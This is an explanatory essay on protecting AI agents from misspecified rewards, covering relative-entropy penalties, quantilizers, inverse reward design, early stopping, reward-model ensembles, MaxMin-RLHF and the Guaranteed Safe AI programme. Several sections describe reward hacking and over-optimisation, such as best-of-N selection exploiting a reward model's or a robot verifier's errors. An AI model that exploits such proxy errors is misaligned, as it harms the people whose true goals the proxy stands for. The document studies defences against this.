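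A common precaution is to penalise an agent for moving away from a reference policy. Developers of language models do this when they train a model on learned rewards, using the model as it was before that training as π0. The usual penalty is relative entropy, also known as KL divergence:

KL(π, π0) = Σ π(a)·log[π(a)/π0(a)].

It is 0 when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π gives more probability to actions that are rare under π0. For a single decision, the agent maximises

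Σ π(a)·r(a) − (1/β)·KL(π, π0),

where r is the proxy reward and a smaller β makes the penalty stronger.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that an agent with any convex penalty is in effect playing against an adversary. The adversary alters the reward function, but pays a price for moving it away from the proxy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned that price into a set of reward functions. With the relative-entropy penalty, the adversary may subtract an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action a, or raise the reward by making Δ(a) negative, as long as

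Σ π0(a)·exp(β·Δ(a)) ≤ 1.

The penalised objective equals the lowest expected reward that π gets under any r − Δ in this set. An agent that maximises this objective is therefore a maxmin agent, and π0 and β determine its candidate set.

The proof takes two steps. Because the logarithm is concave, an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so

Σ π(a)·log[π0(a)·exp(β·Δ(a))/π(a)] ≤ log Σ π0(a)·exp(β·Δ(a)) ≤ 0.

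The left side equals β·Σ π(a)·Δ(a) − KL(π, π0), so the adversary can't lower the expected reward by more than KL(π, π0)/β. It can reach this limit by choosing Δ(a) = (1/β)·log[π(a)/π0(a)], which satisfies the condition with equality. The adversary cuts the reward most for the actions whose probability the agent has raised most. When the agent acts over many steps, the same condition applies separately in each state.

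Suppose the garden assistant's proxy is r1, its reference policy picks each option with probability 1/3, and β is 0.2. The best policy gives each option a probability proportional to π0(a)·exp(β·r(a)):

| Option | Proxy score | Probability under π0 | Probability with the penalty | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: build a playground | 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 6.5 |
| B: leave it wild | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 6.5 |
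| C: do half of each | 5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 6.5 |

This policy earns 7.88 on average under the proxy. The penalty subtracts 1.33, which leaves a guarantee of about 6.5. The worst-case reward function gives all three options the same score, so the agent is indifferent among them. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, in general, the worst-case reward for the best penalised policy makes the agent indifferent among the actions that policy uses. The worst-case reward resembles a least favourable prior. Husain and colleagues prove that the penalised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward, although in the garden every other policy is optimal for it too.

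### What the penalty leaves out

The assistant's policy scores only 1.9 under r2, while picking an option at random scores 4.3. The guarantee of 6.5 doesn't apply because r2 is outside the set, and no choice of β would include it. If Δ satisfies the adversary's condition, its average under π0 can't be positive, so the reference policy scores at least as high under every reward function in the set as it does under the proxy. It scores 5 under r1 but only 4.3 under r2.

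Adding 1 to every score under r2 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, and makes r2 eligible only if β is below about 0.012. With β that low, the assistant would build the playground with probability 0.35, barely different from the reference. So the penalty protects against moderate errors in the scores of particular options, but it gives little protection if the owner's values are quite different, unless the agent hardly optimises at all.

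Small changes to the form of the penalty also change the set. Many agents receive a bonus for the randomness, or entropy, of their policy. This bonus leads to the same behaviour as a relative-entropy penalty with a uniform reference policy, but it adds a constant to the objective. In the garden that constant is 5.5, so the supposed guarantee would be 12.0, although the policy earns only 7.88 under the proxy itself. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the set behind an entropy bonus doesn't include the original reward function. Earlier work used entropy and seemed to find that a stronger penalty could make an agent less robust. With relative entropy, a stronger penalty makes the agent more robust, as expected.

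Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent in a small grid world, which earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the worst-case reward function lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises it for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty made the agent robust to larger reductions in reward, but lowered its objective value. The experiments show the worst cases that the theorem predicts, but don't test whether real mistakes in rewards resemble them.

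Some mistakes are too extreme for the penalty to control at any strength. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error under π0 falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows. Suppose the proxy overrates one response by a million points, and π0 produces that response once in a trillion times. An agent that produces it once in a thousand times gains about 1,000 points under the proxy. The relative entropy is only about 0.02, so the penalty won't deter the agent unless β is below about 0.00002. A heavy-tailed distribution always includes more extreme errors that require an even smaller β, so no positive β is small enough. The sum in the adversary's condition is infinite for every positive β, so the true reward function stays outside the set even if we add a constant to it.

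### Sampling from the best of ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the probabilities of actions directly. Her quantilizer ranks actions by their expected proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), suggests a reference distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them.

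*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact rule that also handles ties. Let M be the lowest threshold such that actions scoring above M have a total probability of at most q under the reference distribution. The quantilizer divides the reference probabilities of actions scoring above M by q. It then splits the remaining probability among actions scoring exactly M, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

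Suppose gardeners in the area leave such plots wild 50% of the time, build a playground 5% of the time and do half of each 45% of the time. With r1 again as the proxy and q = 0.1, the probability of building a playground rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 goes to doing half of each.

Now suppose the proxy overstates the value of each action by an unknown cost c(a), which is never negative and averages at most K under the reference distribution. The quantilizer's probability for an action, Q(a), is never more than π0(a)/q. Its expected cost is therefore

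Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ π0(a)·c(a) ≤ K/q.

With K = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most K/q = 0.1. In the garden example, suppose that playgrounds do 2 points of damage that the proxy leaves out. The average harm is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 under the reference distribution and 0.5 × 2 = 1 under the quantilizer, which equals K/q with K = 0.1 and q = 0.1.

This too is a worst case over a set of reward functions, which contains every r − c whose c satisfies the two conditions. For any policy, the worst such c puts all the cost on the action whose probability the policy has multiplied the most. To keep the expected cost within K/q for every c, a policy must therefore never make an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally. The policy that earns the most proxy reward within that limit multiplies the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by 1/q, starting from the top, until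 they add up to 1. A quantilizer does this, which is why Taylor could prove that no other policy with the same protection earns more proxy reward.

The limit also prevents the trick with heavy tails. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces the one-in-a-trillion response at most once in ten billion tries. A limit on relative entropy constrains an average, so it allows a single action to become enormously more likely if that action remains fairly rare.

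An assistant can choose q by maximising the expected proxy reward minus K/q. With K = 0.1, it sets q to 0.05 and always builds the playground, which guarantees 10 − 2 = 8. With K = 0.3, it sets q to 0.5 and does half of each with probability 0.9, which guarantees 5.5 − 0.6 = 4.9. The right q depends on K, and the proxy contains no information about K, so someone has to know how badly ordinary behaviour tends to go.

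### When a quantilizer gives no protection

The bound gives no protection once K/q reaches the largest possible cost. If one ordinary action in a thousand causes a disaster with a cost of 1, then K = 0.001, and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may cause the disaster every time.

The bound also depends on costs never being negative. Suppose the proxy overrates 1% of actions by 100 points and underrates the rest by 1 point. The average error under the reference distribution is only 0.01, and dividing by q = 0.01 gives a bound of 1. But if the overrated actions are the top 1%, the quantilizer always picks one of them and loses 100. The designer has to bound the average overestimate without letting underestimates cancel it, which raises K to 1 and the bound to 100.

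Repeated decisions weaken the protection too. An assistant that makes ten decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. If the harm comes from the whole sequence rather than any one action, the bound grows by the same factor. Quantilizing over complete ten-step plans restores the original bound. But a factor of 10 for the whole plan averages only about 1.26 per decision, so the assistant can improve very little on ordinary behaviour.

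MIRI lists the trouble with repeated games among Taylor's own findings, along with poor performance when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. MIRI also answers an older objection to agents that aim for "good enough", that they might build a maximiser to do the work. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people rarely would, because it is at most 1/q times as likely to do it as they are.

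*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilizing to agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. Suppose that 100 states appear to give a high reward and one of them has a faulty sensor. A quantilizing agent picks among them at random and ends up in the faulty state 1% of the time, while a maximiser goes there whenever the fault produces the highest reading. The paper sets the threshold for a high reward by hand and leaves open how an agent could adjust it while learning. How to train a quantilizer is also still an open problem, according to one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

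Best-of-N sampling, which developers already use with language models, approximates a quantilizer and needs no training. The agent draws N actions from the reference distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy reward. It can choose an action a only if a is among the N draws, which has probability at most N·π0(a). The expected cost is therefore at most N·K, so best-of-100 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. As N grows, the bound gets weaker and the method gives less protection in practice.

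### Using the proxy as evidence

A designer usually chooses a reward function because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2017 and called it inverse reward design. The method assumes that, if the true reward function is r, the designer writes the proxy p with a probability proportional to

exp(β·V(πp, r)),

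where πp is the agent's policy for the proxy and V is its value in the environment where the designer developed it. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over true reward functions. A function remains plausible if the proxy led to good behaviour under it during development, even if it disagrees with the proxy about things the designer never encountered.

*Inverse Reward Design* tests the method in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer writes a proxy reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, but the robot later finds lava on its map. Nothing during development indicated how to value lava, so the plausible reward functions disagree about it. The robot draws a sample of these functions and picks the route whose worst value across the sample is highest. A robot that simply maximized the proxy often crossed the lava, whereas the cautious robot mostly went around it.

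Suppose a route through lava saves 4 points of travel, and the plausible values of crossing lava range evenly from −10 to 10. The average value of crossing is 0, so a robot that plans with the mean reward function takes the shortcut. A maxmin robot judges the shortcut by its worst value, 4 − 10 = −6, and avoids it.

The same robot would also avoid harmless sand, or a bridge, if the designer hadn't included it. The robot is cautious only about differences it can represent. If its sensors can't distinguish lava from red soil, every candidate reward function gives them the same value, and a robot that has learned that red soil is safe will also cross lava.

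### Stopping before the true reward falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, optimising a proxy often improves the true reward at first and then makes it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which Jacek Karwowski and colleagues published in 2023, explains this geometrically and derives a rule for when to stop optimising.

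A policy's value is r·f, where r is the reward and f is the policy's occupancy measure, so training on a proxy reward moves f in the proxy's direction. When f reaches a face of the polytope of possible occupancy measures, it has to move along that face, so its direction turns away from the proxy's. Each further face that f meets can only increase the angle between the two directions.

Suppose the true reward function lies within an angle θ of the proxy, after we remove the parts of both that no policy can affect, such as constants and potential shaping. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which f moves. The angle between the true reward and that direction is then at most φ + θ. If φ + θ is below 90°, the move raises the value under every reward function within θ of the proxy. Above 90°, it may lower the value under at least one of them. With θ = 30°, training should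 stop when φ reaches 60°.

Every step before that point is an improvement under every candidate, so the final policy is at least as good as the starting policy whichever candidate is right. This satisfies the criterion at the start of this section, with the starting policy as π0. But if the estimate of θ is too small, the true reward function may lie outside the set, and the guarantee may not hold. If the estimate is 90° or more, the agent can't safely take even the first step.

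Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in many small environments, varying the distance between the true reward and the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in about 19% of their experiments. Early stopping prevented the fall but sometimes gave up a lot of reward, because it guards against the least favourable reward function within θ of the proxy, even when the true one is better than that.

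### Reward models that disagree

Developers of language models usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores as the proxy. A more cautious method is to train several reward models and give each response the lowest of their scores. Suppose three models all give a plain answer 7, while they give a padded answer 10, 9 and 4. The padded answer has the higher average, 7.7, but this method ranks the plain answer higher because the padded answer's lowest score is 4.

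Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles (groups) of reward models in 2023. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure the "true" reward, and made 25% of the training labels wrong to imitate human error. With best-of-N sampling, scoring each response by the lowest reward any model gave it, or penalising disagreement between models, almost eliminated the decline in true reward and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, both methods reduced the decline, and adding a small relative-entropy penalty prevented it with no loss of performance.

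In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because the models can share errors. If all three models score the padded answer 9, its minimum score is 9 and it is chosen. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pre-training did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, but even their members shared some errors. The members of an ensemble are the candidate set, and training several models on similar data doesn't ensure that any of them is right.

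More recent work examines how far selection can go before it becomes harmful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which selection inevitably over-optimises a proxy, and characterises the threshold where this begins. Audrey Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that best-of-N sampling can perform well with the right N but does worse when N is too large. They proposed a more pessimistic sampling method whose performance doesn't get worse as N grows. *Whether or Where?* (2026) looks for warning signs in how well calibrated a reward model's highest scores are.

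*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest expected reward a policy can reach at each level of relative entropy. In its experiments, best-of-N sampling comes close to that limit for every N. Best-of-N is therefore an efficient way to optimise a reward model, but this doesn't help if the reward model is wrong. The paper also offers a theoretical explanation of why ensembles reduce over-optimisation, an effect that earlier work had shown only by experiment.

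A developer can also apply pessimism without an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score when a response is unlike those the language model typically produces. Ideally, the adjusted score never exceeds the true reward and is close to it for good responses. The paper tests this method with best-of-N sampling on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But an unusual response may be very good, and the penalty lowers its score whether or not the reward model overestimated it. The penalty also doesn't correct errors in the reward model's scores for typical responses.

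Results for robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots using images and written instructions. A verifier scores candidates for safety and for progress on the task. With more candidates, selection increasingly favours those that the verifier overrates. The paper compares always taking the best-scoring of 75 candidates with a softer rule that picks at random but favours higher scores. Across 60 cases, each repeated ten times, no setting of the softer rule was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding safety violations under every type of verifier error. The paper describes the softer rule's benefit as modest. This fits the theory, since a softer rule limits how far the robot exploits the verifier's mistakes but doesn't correct them.

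### Training for the group that does worst

In these experiments, the candidate reward functions are guesses about a single standard of quality. When the reward functions belong to different groups of people, maximising the worst case serves fairness rather than caution. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues developed MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts people into groups by their choices, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward across the groups.

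They compared it with standard training on a single reward model, which mostly reflects the majority when groups disagree. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, their method raised the rate at which the model's responses won comparisons by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, without worsening results for the majority. This is good evidence that averaging can neglect small groups unnecessarily. It is weaker evidence about cases where one group can gain only if another loses.

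Taking the minimum also requires comparable scores, which choices between pairs of responses don't supply. The standard model says that someone prefers response x to response y with probability

1/(1 + e^(−[r(x) − r(y)])).

Only the difference r(x) − r(y) matters, so the zero point of each group's scores is arbitrary, yet the choice of zero can decide which group counts as worst off. The size of the difference reflects how consistently people choose. If 73% of one group prefers x to y, the difference is about 1, and if 95% of another group does, it is about 3. The first group may care just as much but be more divided.

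Protection also depends on finding the right groups. If the method merges two groups with opposed values, it trains on their average, and the smaller group may again be poorly served without this appearing in the minimum.

### Guaranteed safe AI

These methods all limit the harm from an agent's mistakes while it optimises something. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking the agent against a separate requirement. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes the effects of the agent's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or a quantitative bound. The specification can be a bounded reward function or a rule, such as a limit on the probability of injury. The reward function must be bounded so that an agent can satisfy it completely and has no reason to keep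 optimising.

The proposal calls for Knightian uncertainty in the world model. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the model can contain a set of possible human behaviours, and the verifier must then check the specification against each one. It is less clear whether the uncertainty extends to values. The main definition allows a set of safety specifications or a distribution over them, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend because a single adequate specification is hard to write. But their formal definition makes Knightian uncertainty explicit only in the world model, which returns a set of probability distributions, while the specification returns one number between 0 and 1 for each policy and world model.

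The formal definition still leaves room for uncertain values. One way to handle them is to score a plan under several reward specifications and use the lowest score. Another is to set a separate threshold for each specification, which avoids putting them on a common scale, but it may be impossible to meet all the thresholds together. In the garden, for example, no plan or mixture of plans guarantees 6 under both r1 and r2.

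We could also treat what people value as a hidden part of the world, as in the extension of infra-Bayesianism to unknown values. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining harm by unobserved facts, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. A world model could then represent Knightian uncertainty about values as a set of possible judgements, while the specification stays fixed. This works only if the set includes the judgement those people would actually make. The verifier can prove that a policy is safe for every judgement in the set, but not that the set is complete.

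Learned reward functions are often ambiguous, and a specification may have to be very accurate if a capable system optimises against it. Errors in the world model also weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%. No similar formula covers a wrong specification, because a proof can be valid at every step and still concern the wrong goal.

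Dalrymple launched a programme based on this approach, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI*, an updated plan from May 2026 by the programme's current director, Ammann, makes a similar division. The programme seeks a modelling framework that can handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. For specifications, it looks to deliberation among the people affected and formal bargaining between their preferences, including cases where information about those preferences is incomplete. This suits owners who disagree better than one owner who hasn't decided, since bargaining needs parties with some idea of what they want.

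The programme has also changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the change to rapid progress in general AI systems, which made it more useful to improve the mathematical tools than to build specialised AI to use them. Ammann says that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to improving the tools, and that the first applications will be in cybersecurity. Specifications are often easier to write in that field. For example, a translated program should do the same thing as the original and lack certain security flaws. Complete success in cybersecurity would still not show how to specify what an undecided owner wants from a garden.
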